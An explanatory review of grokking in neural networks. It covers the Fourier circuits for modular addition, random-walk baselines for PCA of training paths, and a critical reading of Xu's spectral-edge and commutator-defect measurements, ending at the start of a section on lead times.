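# Spectral edges and low-dimensional structure as explanations of sudden generalisation in neural networks

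## Grokking and the mathematics needed to study it

Grokking is generalisation that appears, often abruptly, long after a neural network has fitted its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of training examples. Researchers set aside other examples as a test set, and a network generalises if it gets those right too. Training and test accuracy usually rise more or less together. In grokking, training accuracy reaches nearly 100% while test accuracy stays near chance, and test accuracy climbs to nearly 100% only after much more training.

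*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported and named the effect. The group, mostly at OpenAI, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to complete tables of arithmetic. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights. One table held division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. The network trained on half of the equations in the table and had to supply the answers to the other half. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

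The network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half of this division table in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and test accuracy took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall.

The delay before generalisation depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees in training. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, Power and colleagues found that removing one more percent of the data added 40–50% to the median time before generalisation. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves tend to track each other. On some tables, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, the network never generalised within the training budget. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and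 molecules, and also eliminated it on arithmetic tasks, so grokking depends on how the network is trained as well as on the task.

### A delay and a jump

The two puzzles of grokking are why a network generalises so long after it has fitted its training data, and why generalisation then happens quickly.

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines the delay as the first step at which test accuracy passes some threshold (the grokking step) divided by the first step at which training accuracy passes the same threshold. For the division run, this ratio is around 1,000. Changing the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 changes the ratio, but a factor of a thousand is too large to be an artefact of the threshold.

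The jump can look more sudden than it is, because grokking plots usually have a logarithmic time axis, which squeezes late events together. In the division run, the climb happens somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, so on an ordinary axis the flat stretch would fill only the first tenth of the plot. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) gives precise timings for a modular-addition run. The network had memorised its training data by epoch 476 (an epoch is one pass through that data). The main fall in test loss began at epoch 2,390 and ended at epoch 9,830, so it lasted almost four times as long as the wait between memorisation and the start of the fall.

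Accuracy can also make learning look more sudden than it is, because it counts an answer as right only when the correct option has the highest score. In Zhao's example, a network's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, a large improvement that may still leave its accuracy at zero. Amir (2026) proved that accuracy can mislead in this way in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*. He constructed a family of idealised training runs in which the delay grows without limit while accuracy takes less and less time to rise from zero to one. During that rise, the loss on new data hardly moves and the network's features do not change at all. A steep accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the network, and an explanation of grokking needs to track some other quantity.

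### The weights as a moving point

A network with two weights can be represented as a point in a plane, with one weight as the horizontal coordinate and the other as the vertical. Similarly, a network with 290,000 weights is a point in a space of 290,000 dimensions, where distances, angles and straight lines work as they do in the plane. Training moves the point, and the route it takes is called the path of the weights. An update is the change in all the weights between two training steps or two saved checkpoints, written as one vector.

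Suppose a two-weight network starts at $(0,0)$ and makes two updates, $(5,4)$ and then $(4,5)$. Both point mostly along the diagonal. Singular values make "mostly" exact. Stack the updates as the rows of a matrix:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular value decomposition finds the direction in which the rows together have the greatest extent, then the direction of greatest extent at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the leading direction is the diagonal $(1,1)$, with singular value 9, and the other is $(1,-1)$, with singular value 1. The squared singular values add up to the total squared length of the rows, so the diagonal accounts for 81/82, or 98.8%, of the movement. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. This matrix has rank 2, but a rank-1 approximation would lose very little.

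Principal component analysis is the same operation after subtracting the average row, so it measures variation around the mean. It also works on the positions instead of the updates. The point visited $(0,0)$, $(5,4)$ and $(9,9)$, and the first principal component of those three positions, again the diagonal, accounts for 99.6% of their variance. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) uses this share, $\sigma_1^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, to describe how nearly straight a training path is.

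The result can depend a good deal on whether one uses updates or positions, and on whether one centres them. Subtracting the average from the two updates above removes their shared drift and leaves only the variation around it, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$, so the leading direction changes from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$.

### Curvature, the tangent kernel and weight decay

The loss is a function of the network's weights, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The slope of the loss, or gradient, determines the direction of each step. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. A small step along one of its eigenvectors changes the gradient only along that eigenvector, and the corresponding eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves in that direction.

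Curvature alone can make events in the same training run happen on very different timescales. For example, the loss $L=\tfrac12(100x^2+y^2)$ is a long narrow valley whose Hessian has eigenvalues 100 and 1. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-100\eta$ and $y$ by $1-\eta$. At $\eta=0.01$, the steep coordinate $x$ reaches its minimum in a single step, while the shallow coordinate $y$ shrinks by 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. Raising the learning rate can't fix this, because above 0.02 the steep coordinate overshoots further with each step.

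Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, described the Hessians of neural networks as having a few strongly curved directions and a large flat bulk, with the gradient lying mostly in the curved directions. However, the most curved directions are not always the ones that matter. In the valley above, all movement after the first step is along the less curved direction. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point more generally, and ranks Hessian directions by how much of the gradient they contain instead of by their curvature.

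The neural tangent kernel answers a related question about outputs: if training nudges the network's answer on one input, how far does the answer on another input move? For a network $f$ with weights $\theta_p$ and a single output it is

$$K(x,x')=\sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_p}.$$

For the straight line $f(x)=ax+b$, with weights $a$ and $b$, this gives $K(x,x')=xx'+1$. A step that raises the output at $x=2$ by 5 small units raises it at $x=3$ by 7 and lowers it at $x=-1$ by 1. The kernel carries information about generalisation because it connects training inputs to inputs outside the training set.

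*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the kernel of that name and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. When the kernel is constant and the loss is squared error, the network's error splits into components, each of which shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to one eigenvalue of the kernel. A component whose eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as long to learn. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel changes during training, and this change is one way to make precise the idea that a network learns new features.

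The last and simplest ingredient is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Most grokking experiments train with AdamW. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced this optimiser, which applies the decay separately from the gradient update and shrinks all weights at the same rate. At each step it subtracts $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the weights $\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. A common setting in this literature is $\eta=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, which removes 0.1% of every weight per step. At that rate, a weight that no longer receives gradient updates shrinks to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps.

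This shrinkage keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted its data, when the gradient of the training loss has almost vanished. Zhao describes the result as a slow drift through the region of low training loss, from a solution that stores each answer separately towards one that reuses a rule, provided the rule can work with smaller weights.

It is less clear how much grokking depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions, but they ran their division example without it to show how late generalisation can come. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove for a simple model that grokking can occur without weight decay, and that too much decay prevents the model from ever reaching the target accuracy. However, the modular-addition transformers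 described in the next few paragraphs did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Weight decay therefore strongly affects when grokking occurs, but is not required in every setting.

### How a few frequencies solve modular addition

Researchers understand in unusual detail what a network has learned after it groks modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113 and found that it turns numbers into angles.

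The method is easier to see with a smaller modulus, such as 7. The numbers 0 to 6 are spaced evenly round a circle, 51.4° apart. Adding 3 and 6 means rotating by 154.3° and then by 308.6°. The total is 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This matches the arithmetic, since 3 + 6 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Rotation wraps round automatically, which makes modular addition less awkward on a circle than in a table.

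A network has to give a score to every candidate answer $c$. It can use

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency. The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and lower for all the others. Frequency 1 is the circle just described. Frequency 2 goes round twice as fast, so that neighbouring numbers land twice as far apart. Adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer from its rivals, as the sums for modulus 7 show:

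| Distance of candidate from right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answer with one frequency, 1.60 higher with two and 3.50 higher with three. At modulus 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015, because a wrong answer always lies right next to the correct one on the circle. The network therefore needs several frequencies, but far fewer than the 56 available.

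The network starts from the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ separately and has to combine them into those of $a+b$. It can do this with the identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$ and a matching one for the sine. Nanda and colleagues found these products in the network's middle layers. The final matrices then compare the result with each candidate $c$.

Their network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that converts its 512 internal units into scores for 113 answers has, to a close approximation, rank 10 out of a possible 113, with one cosine and one sine for each frequency. The remainder amounts to less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The learned solution is low-dimensional in the sense that these ten directions are enough to read off all 12,769 entries of the addition table.

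Besides the good fit, there is evidence from two experiments by Nanda and colleagues. When they kept only the components of the outputs at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead removed the ten directions from the internal units, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

They also followed these components through training. The network memorised its training data up to epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the Fourier mechanism grew while training and test loss both stayed flat. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. So for much of the delay in this network, the Fourier mechanism was growing without a visible effect on accuracy. Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to predict when the drop would come.

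All of this was known before anyone connected grokking with a spectral edge. Power and colleagues saw circles in a plot of their network's output weights. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, plotted the first two principal components of the vectors that a transformer learns for its input symbols. The plot was disordered at 1,000 iterations, when training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 10%, but clearly structured at 20,000, when both were 100%. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports low rank and sparse frequencies together in recurrent networks. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers and a number equal to about half the modulus in simpler one-layer networks, and different training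 settings led to different circuits.

A description of the finished solution also does not explain its timing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) criticises the work on Fourier circuits for not explaining why grokking takes so long. Trigonometry guarantees that a compact solution exists, but does not determine when gradient descent will find it.

### Path, weights and features

"Low-dimensional" can describe the path the weights take during training, the weight matrices, or the features, which are the internal numbers (activations) a network computes from its inputs. Low dimensionality in one doesn't imply it in the others, so arguments about grokking go wrong when they switch between these meanings.

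A path can be as simple as possible while the matrices on it are not. Let a 2×2 weight matrix grow from zero as

$$\begin{pmatrix}t&0\\0&t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The path is a straight line, one-dimensional, yet every matrix after the start has full rank. Now let it move as

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos t&\sin t\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every matrix on the path has rank 1, but the path is a circle and needs two dimensions. Features are a further step removed from the weights, because they also depend on the inputs and on nonlinear operations between the layers. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) moved the weights of a modular-arithmetic transformer along a single dominant direction and measured how the activations changed across all inputs. The changes had an effective rank of about 40, out of a possible 128. Effective rank is a continuous measure of how many directions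 contribute appreciably to a matrix.

The ten directions of Nanda and colleagues describe a weight matrix and the features it acts on, while a nearly straight training path describes how the weights change during training. Finding one does not establish the other, and any connection between them has to be shown by experiment.

In a series of papers that began in February 2026, Yongzhong Xu claims that such a connection exists and that it explains the jump. The earliest, *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026), reported that transformers learning modular arithmetic soon settle onto paths of three or four dimensions. In March, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) built a theory on measurements of this kind. Xu orders the directions of a network's recent updates by their singular values and looks for the widest gap in the list, the spectral edge, which divides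 a few dominant directions from the rest. According to the theory, sharp transitions in learning happen when this gap opens or collapses, and the network's design affects them only through the eigenvalues of its tangent kernel and the curvatures of its Hessian. Xu describes grokking as a consequence of the gap, which is a much stronger claim than that the gap moves around the time a network groks.

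## Training paths that stay close to a few directions

The spectral-edge theory grew out of the observation that a network's weights seem to move mostly along a few directions during training. Whether this is surprising depends on what a path with no preferred direction would look like.

### The trajectory subspace

Suppose a training run saves a snapshot of its weights every 100 steps. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ the snapshots, each written as one long vector. Subtract the initial weights from every snapshot and stack the results as rows:

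$$X=\begin{pmatrix}\theta_1-\theta_0\\ \vdots\\ \theta_T-\theta_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is a displacement, the total movement since the start of training. Let $v_1,v_2,\dots$ be the singular directions of $X$, leading direction first. The trajectory subspace with $K$ dimensions is the set of points

$$\theta_0+a_1v_1+\dots+a_Kv_K,$$

where the coefficients can be any numbers. Xu calls it the execution manifold, although it is flat.

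A training path recorded as snapshots spans at most as many dimensions as there are snapshots. A run of 3,000 steps with a snapshot every 100 spans at most 30, so it must leave nearly all of the weight space unexplored. It is more informative to measure how unevenly the movement divides among those 30 directions.

In the earliest of the February 2026 papers, Xu trained transformers on a variant of modular addition. Each input was a sequence of 32 symbols with up to six marked numbers among distractors, and the network had to add the marked numbers modulo 8 or 16. The networks had only attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. Xu ran principal component analysis on the path of each attention matrix, a table of 16,384 weights, over training. Three or four components accounted for 90% of the variance, and the path settled into them within the first 20–30%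 of training. Different random starting weights gave about the same number of components but different directions. Networks that also had the usual feed-forward layers between the attention layers showed no clear collapse onto a few directions.

The paper on grokking itself used an ordinary two-layer transformer with about 290,000 weights. Xu trained it on six operations modulo 97, with three random seeds each, both with and without weight decay, which makes 36 runs. With weight decay, four of the operations grokked: $a+b$, $a-b$, $ab$ and $a^2+b^2$. They reached 90% test accuracy after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps on average. The other two, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, never generalised. In the runs that grokked, the first component held 68–83% of the variance of the attention matrices' paths, and Xu concluded that the evolution of the weights is "essentially one-dimensional". (A later passage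 of the same paper gives 70–94%.)

### How concentrated a random walk is

Principal component analysis picks out a preferred direction even in a random walk, where every step goes in a new random direction and none is preferred.

A walk with three steps of length 1, each at right angles to the others, can pass through the positions $(1,0,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The steps use all three dimensions equally, but one direction accounts for 84% of the squared length of the positions, or 75% of their variance after centring. This is because each position is the sum of all the steps so far. The first step contributes to all three positions and the last to only one, so the positions are similar to each other even though the steps are not.

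The same calculation works for a long walk. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. The inner product of two positions $x_s$ and $x_t$ therefore just counts the steps they have in common:

$$x_s\cdot x_t\approx\min(s,t).$$

The eigenvalues of this table of inner products are the squared singular values of the path. The inverse of the table has 2s on the diagonal and −1s beside it (apart from a 1 in the last corner), which is the matrix that takes second differences of a sequence. Its eigenvectors are waves, like those of a vibrating string. Measured from its starting point, the walk corresponds to a string with one end fixed and the other free, which can hold a quarter of a wave, three quarters, five quarters and so on. The $k$th eigenvalue is then proportional to $1/(k-\tfrac12)^2$. These terms add up to $\pi^2/2$, and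 the first of them is 4, so the first component has a share of

$$\frac{4}{\pi^2/2}=\frac{8}{\pi^2}\approx 81\%.$$

Centring frees the fixed end. The string now holds half a wave, a whole wave, and so on, the eigenvalues are proportional to $1/k^2$, and these terms add up to $\pi^2/6$. The share of the first component becomes

$$\frac{1}{\pi^2/6}=\frac{6}{\pi^2}\approx 61\%.$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived the centred result, in which the $k$th component has a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, and confirmed it on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Adding momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, doesn't change these shares in the limit of a long walk. A constant drift takes over the first component and leaves the others unchanged.

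They then trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The shares of its training path's components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger. So a first component above the random-walk level can mean only that the weights drift in some overall direction as they wander, which is a much weaker property than moving along a line.

### Xu's paths against this baseline

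The right baseline depends on whether the data are centred. Xu centres them in the two papers above but not in two others. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026), Xu studied a language model with 51 million weights learning from short stories. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), Xu trained a transformer with about 300,000 weights on two or three arithmetic tasks at once. Xu argues in both of these papers that centring would remove the steady drift under study.

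| Path | Centred? | First component | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices, one arithmetic task | Yes | 68–83% | 61% |
| Blocks of the language model | No | 78–81% | 81% |
| Attention matrices, three arithmetic tasks | No, by the paper's account | 49–65% | 81% |
| Whole network, two or three arithmetic tasks | No | 90–97% | 81% |

For one arithmetic task, the excess over a random walk is 7 to 22 percentage points. In the earliest paper, three or four components explain 90% of the variance, compared with six for a random walk, which is not a dramatic difference.

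Xu reports the single-task excess as 5–20 standard deviations. The excess is real, but this figure doesn't indicate how large it is. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) explains that the comparison is with synthetic walks that have the same step lengths as the real path but random directions. Two random directions in 16,384 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.008, so all such walks look nearly alike and their first components hardly vary. Even a modest excess therefore amounts to many standard deviations.

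Some of it may come from weight decay rather than from what the network learns. At the settings of these runs, decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step, so after 3,000 steps it would by itself have shrunk the initial weights by 95%. This shrinkage moves the weights in a straight line towards zero, and the synthetic walks don't include it. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because Xu's runs without it also had fairly high first components.

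The language model's 78–81% is what an uncentred random walk would give, so it does not support the paper's description of the path as "overwhelmingly one-dimensional". Xu also compared the first component with the weight changes between successive snapshots, 200 steps apart. Early in training the cosines were between 0.15 and 0.32, against about 0.01 for an unrelated direction. But the first component is a combination of these changes, so some similarity is expected. Even in a random walk of 50 steps, the typical cosine would be 0.14 and the largest 0.20. The main directions of the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000 were 71° apart, whereas in a random walk they would be almost exactly 90° apart. This is better evidence of a lasting direction, though the effect is small.

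On three arithmetic tasks, the attention matrices' paths were no more concentrated than a random walk. If the paper centred these data, the baseline would be 61%, and the reported shares of 49–65% would fall on both sides of it. A share can fall below the baseline when a path stops spreading out. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a random walk pulled towards a fixed point eventually wanders at a constant distance from it, and its variance then divides more evenly among the components.

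Concentration also does not distinguish the networks that generalise. In Xu's three-task experiments, the first component's share was about 70–80% without weight decay, where the network never grokked, and 50–55% in the runs that grokked. The share also does not change consistently over time. In the three-task runs, it fell from about 80% early in training to 50–60% at the end. Xu reports that it falls before grokking when the network learns to track the depth of nested brackets, but after grokking when it learns to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The paper with these results also describes a fall before grokking in modular arithmetic, whereas the single-task paper describes a rise.

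*Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression in language models, also compared its optimisation paths with random walks that used the same step lengths in shuffled order. Much of the low dimensionality in its smaller models was compatible with a random walk.

### Rebuilding a network from a few components

Shares of variance describe how far the weights move in each direction, but small movements can matter a great deal to what a network computes. A more demanding test is to rebuild the trained network from the first $k$ components and measure its accuracy. The rebuilt weights are

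$$\hat\theta_k=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(v_i\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_0)\big)\,v_i,$$

that is, the initial weights plus the part of the total change that lies along the first $k$ directions. No random-walk argument guarantees that such a network will work.

Xu ran this test on networks that had learned addition, multiplication and $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97 together. In each network, the three tasks share every layer except the output matrix, or head, which is separate for each task. The test accuracies below are from one run with a weight decay of 1.0. Guessing would give about 1%.

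| Components | Share of path | Addition | Multiplication | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 20.4% | 36.7% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 98.0% | 74.4% | 89.2% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 72.5% | 76.2% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 91.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Five directions out of about 315,000 are enough to restore performance on all three tasks. Xu reports that reaching 90% accuracy on every task takes four to eight directions, and individual runs range from three to eight. Networks trained on two tasks needed more, five to ten. Xu argues that the extra task constrains the solution and forces it into fewer directions. Weaker weight decay generally raised the number for both two and three tasks.

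In the table, a single component already gets almost half of the sums of squares right. Adding the second makes everything worse, and the fourth and sixth also reduce accuracy somewhat. This does not fit the paper's summary that accuracy stays near chance until a critical number of components and then jumps. The pattern would be expected if later components partly correct errors that earlier ones introduce, rather than each being a separate piece of the solution. Stopping at an arbitrary point can then leave errors that later components would have corrected.

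Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, a paper dated February 2025 although it cites work from February 2026, repeated the test on the same three tasks with three sizes of network and five strengths of weight decay. All 15 combinations grokked. The criterion was 95% of the fully trained network's accuracy on each task:

| Weights in network | Components for 95% of baseline accuracy | Components for 99% |
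|---|---|---|
| 315,000 | 3–6 | 5–16 |
| 580,000 | 3–5 | 5–15 |
| 2.2 million | 2–4 | 3 to more than 30 |

The largest network needed the fewest components to reach 95%, so the number of components does not simply grow with the number of weights. But at two of the five strengths of weight decay, the same network needed more than 30 components to reach 99%, mainly because of the sum of squares. Addition and multiplication were nearly complete after three to five components.

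The successful rebuilding is more impressive because these networks are so sensitive to small changes in their weights. When Xu multiplied the whole change in a two-task network's weights by 0.95 or 1.05, accuracy fell to about 1%. This rescaling moves the network almost entirely within the trajectory subspace. Most points in the subspace are therefore not solutions, and the few coefficients have to be right as well as the directions.

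That sensitivity makes it harder to interpret the effects of deleting a component. Xu removed the first, second or third component from the final weights and found that each deletion broke all three tasks. Xu takes this to mean that the main directions carry machinery shared by the tasks. But if a 5% change in length can ruin a network, deleting a direction that holds several percent of the movement may ruin it regardless of what that direction does. Deleting the first component also puts back a large part of the random initial weights, which undoes most of what weight decay has done.

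The same objection applies to another of Xu's interpretations. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* describes the first component as a scaffold for memorising the training data, with no ability to generalise. But the three-task networks answered between 9.5% and 59% of the test questions correctly with that component alone, depending on the task and the weight decay.

The main directions of the training path mix the tasks together, but the finished network keeps them partly separate. For each task, Xu found the ten directions in weight space to which that task's loss was most sensitive, and removed them from the final weights. Removing the ten for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10–35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by less than 1%.

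### One direction that fills a whole matrix

Xu found that the change in each weight matrix is close to full rank, even though the path of the network as a whole is low-rank and five directions can rebuild the network. Xu named this contrast "holographic encoding".

There is no contradiction in this, because every matrix on a straight path can have full rank. A 2×2 weight matrix that grows from zero also shows how much damage truncation can do:

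$$W(t)=t\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\5&6\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

One trajectory component rebuilds the final matrix exactly. That matrix has singular values 11 and 1, so a rank-1 approximation keeps $121/122$, or 99.2%, of its squared size:

$$\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\5&6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}5.5&5.5\\5.5&5.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now suppose the network's answer is whichever output is larger. The original matrix turns the input $(1,0)$ into $(6,5)$ and the input $(0,1)$ into $(5,6)$, so the two inputs get different answers. The approximation turns both into $(5.5,5.5)$. Truncation removed less than 1% of the matrix, but it made the two inputs indistinguishable because the difference between their outputs depends entirely on the smaller singular value.

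Truncating the real networks had a similar effect. Xu took the change in each weight matrix of a two-task network, kept the 64 largest of its 128 singular values and added the result back to the initial matrix. Accuracy fell to about 1%. It fell just as far when Xu kept only the larger half of the individual weight changes, although these made up 99.3% of the total squared change. In the three-task networks, the damage from keeping 64 singular values depended on weight decay. The smallest network still had a mean accuracy of 67% with a decay of 0.1, but only 3.5% with a decay of 1.0. The output heads were much easier to compress, with accuracy staying above 99% at rank 64. This fits the rank-10 output matrix that Nanda and colleagues found in their modular-addition network.

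Xu also tried to compress the matrices jointly by writing each one's change as a single row, stacking the rows and truncating the stack. With half of the components kept, accuracy was between 1% and 11%. This comparison is weak because weights at the same position in different matrices have no particular relation to each other, so there is little reason to expect the rows to share a pattern.

Xu concludes that only the training path reveals the compact structure of the solution, and suggests that one could store a grokked network as its initial weights plus three to five components. But for a network with 315,000 weights, each component is also a list of 315,000 numbers, so storing five of them takes more space than storing the network. A single direction would also be enough for any trained network, because the difference between its final and initial weights is one direction. The rebuilding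 experiments show that the main directions of the whole path nearly contain its endpoint, but not that the endpoint has a short description.

The changes may also have near-full rank because weight decay erased the initial weights, rather than because of how networks store algorithms. The change in a matrix is its final value minus its initial value, which is random. The smallest network grokked after about 25,000 steps with a decay of 1.0 and about 157,000 with a decay of 0.1. In either case, decay alone would have erased practically all of the initial weights. The change would then be whatever the network learned minus the entire initial random matrix, which has full rank regardless of what the network learned.

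Xu's measurements fit this explanation well. On average, it took 44–52% of the singular values to account for 90% of the squared change in a matrix, and 77–80% to account for 99%. For a large square matrix of independent random numbers, the figures are 51% and 77%. Truncating such a change and adding it back to the initial matrix leaves some of the initial random values in the network as noise. This noise would do more harm under strong weight decay, where the learned weights are smaller, which matches the pattern Xu found. In the single-task paper, Xu also reports that one singular value comes to dominate the attention matrices themselves around the time of grokking, which is hard to reconcile with a solution that needs every dimension of every matrix. Truncating the final matrices instead of the changes would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xu truncated the changes in both papers.

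## Curvature outside the main directions as an early warning

Xu proposes using the curvature of the loss around the training path as an early warning that a network will grok. How concentrated the path is does not predict this. In Xu's account, the weights move along a narrow corridor while the loss curves more and more steeply to the sides, and the network generalises when the weights leave the corridor. Xu measures the curvature by checking whether swapping two training steps changes the result.

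### Two steps in either order

Each training step uses a small random sample of the data, a mini-batch. Take two mini-batches, A and B, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. Starting from weights $\theta_0$, a step on A followed by a step on B leads to

$$\theta_{AB}=\theta_0-\eta\,g_A(\theta_0)-\eta\,g_B\big(\theta_0-\eta\,g_A(\theta_0)\big).$$

The second gradient belongs to the point that the first step reached. Going back to $\theta_0$ and taking the steps in the reverse order gives $\theta_{BA}$. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps as measured from $\theta_0$:

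$$D=\frac{\|\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|}.$$

For modular arithmetic, Xu measures this for nine pairs of mini-batches and takes the median, always with $\eta=0.001$. The measurement uses plain gradient steps, without the weight decay and rescaling that AdamW applies during training.

The order matters because the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows, and the Hessian describes that change. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) shows that the gap between the end points is a second-order effect, and *Commutator Memory* (2026) writes it as

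$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}=\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B)+O(\eta^3),$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians of the two losses. For quadratic losses the first term is exact.

Suppose the losses are $L_A=\tfrac12x^2$ and $L_B=\tfrac12y^2$, and start from $(1,1)$ with $\eta=0.1$. A step on A reduces $x$ to 0.9, a step on B reduces $y$ to 0.9, and either order ends at $(0.9,0.9)$. The defect is zero even though both losses are curved, because neither step changes the gradient of the other. Now replace the second loss with $L_B=\tfrac12(x+y)^2$:

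| Order | Start | After first step | After second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 1) | (0.9, 1) | (0.71, 0.81) |
| B, then A | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.72, 0.80) |

The end points are 0.0141 apart. The steps from $(1,1)$ have lengths 0.1 and 0.283, so $D=0.5$.

The defect also depends on the size of the gradients. Starting from $(0.1,0.1)$ makes both gradients ten times smaller. The gap between the end points shrinks tenfold, but the product of the step lengths shrinks a hundredfold, so $D$ rises to 5 with the same curvature. Gradients shrink when a network fits its training data, which could explain part of the rise that Xu observes. In a real network the curvature of the loss usually falls at the same time, which may cancel some of this effect. Plotting the gap and the gradients separately would show how much of the rise is due to curvature.

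### Inside and outside the subspace

To locate the curvature, Xu splits the gap $\delta=\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}$ into a part inside the trajectory subspace and a part outside it. If the columns of $Q$ are the main directions of the path, at right angles to each other and of length 1, then

$$\delta=\underbrace{QQ^\top\delta}_{\text{inside}}+\underbrace{(\delta-QQ^\top\delta)}_{\text{outside}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\|\text{outside}\|}{\|\delta\|}.$$

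Xu takes the two leading directions of each attention matrix, or 16 directions in a two-layer network. In all 36 single-task runs, $\rho$ was 1.000 to the reported precision. Xu concludes that the curvature lies outside the subspace and therefore does not push the path out of it. This inference is hard to follow, because a gap that points outside the subspace is a displacement out of it.

The value of $\rho$ is also almost uninformative. A random vector in 290,000 dimensions has about 0.7% of its length inside any given 16-dimensional subspace, which gives $\rho=0.99997$. Xu acknowledges this and adds a comparison with random subspaces, in which the main directions contain 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the gap as random ones do. Xu cites this ratio as evidence that the gap is at right angles to the subspace, but it shows that more of the gap lies in the main directions than chance would predict.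 Most of the curvature lies outside the subspace because the subspace has so few directions.

### Lead times in modular arithmetic

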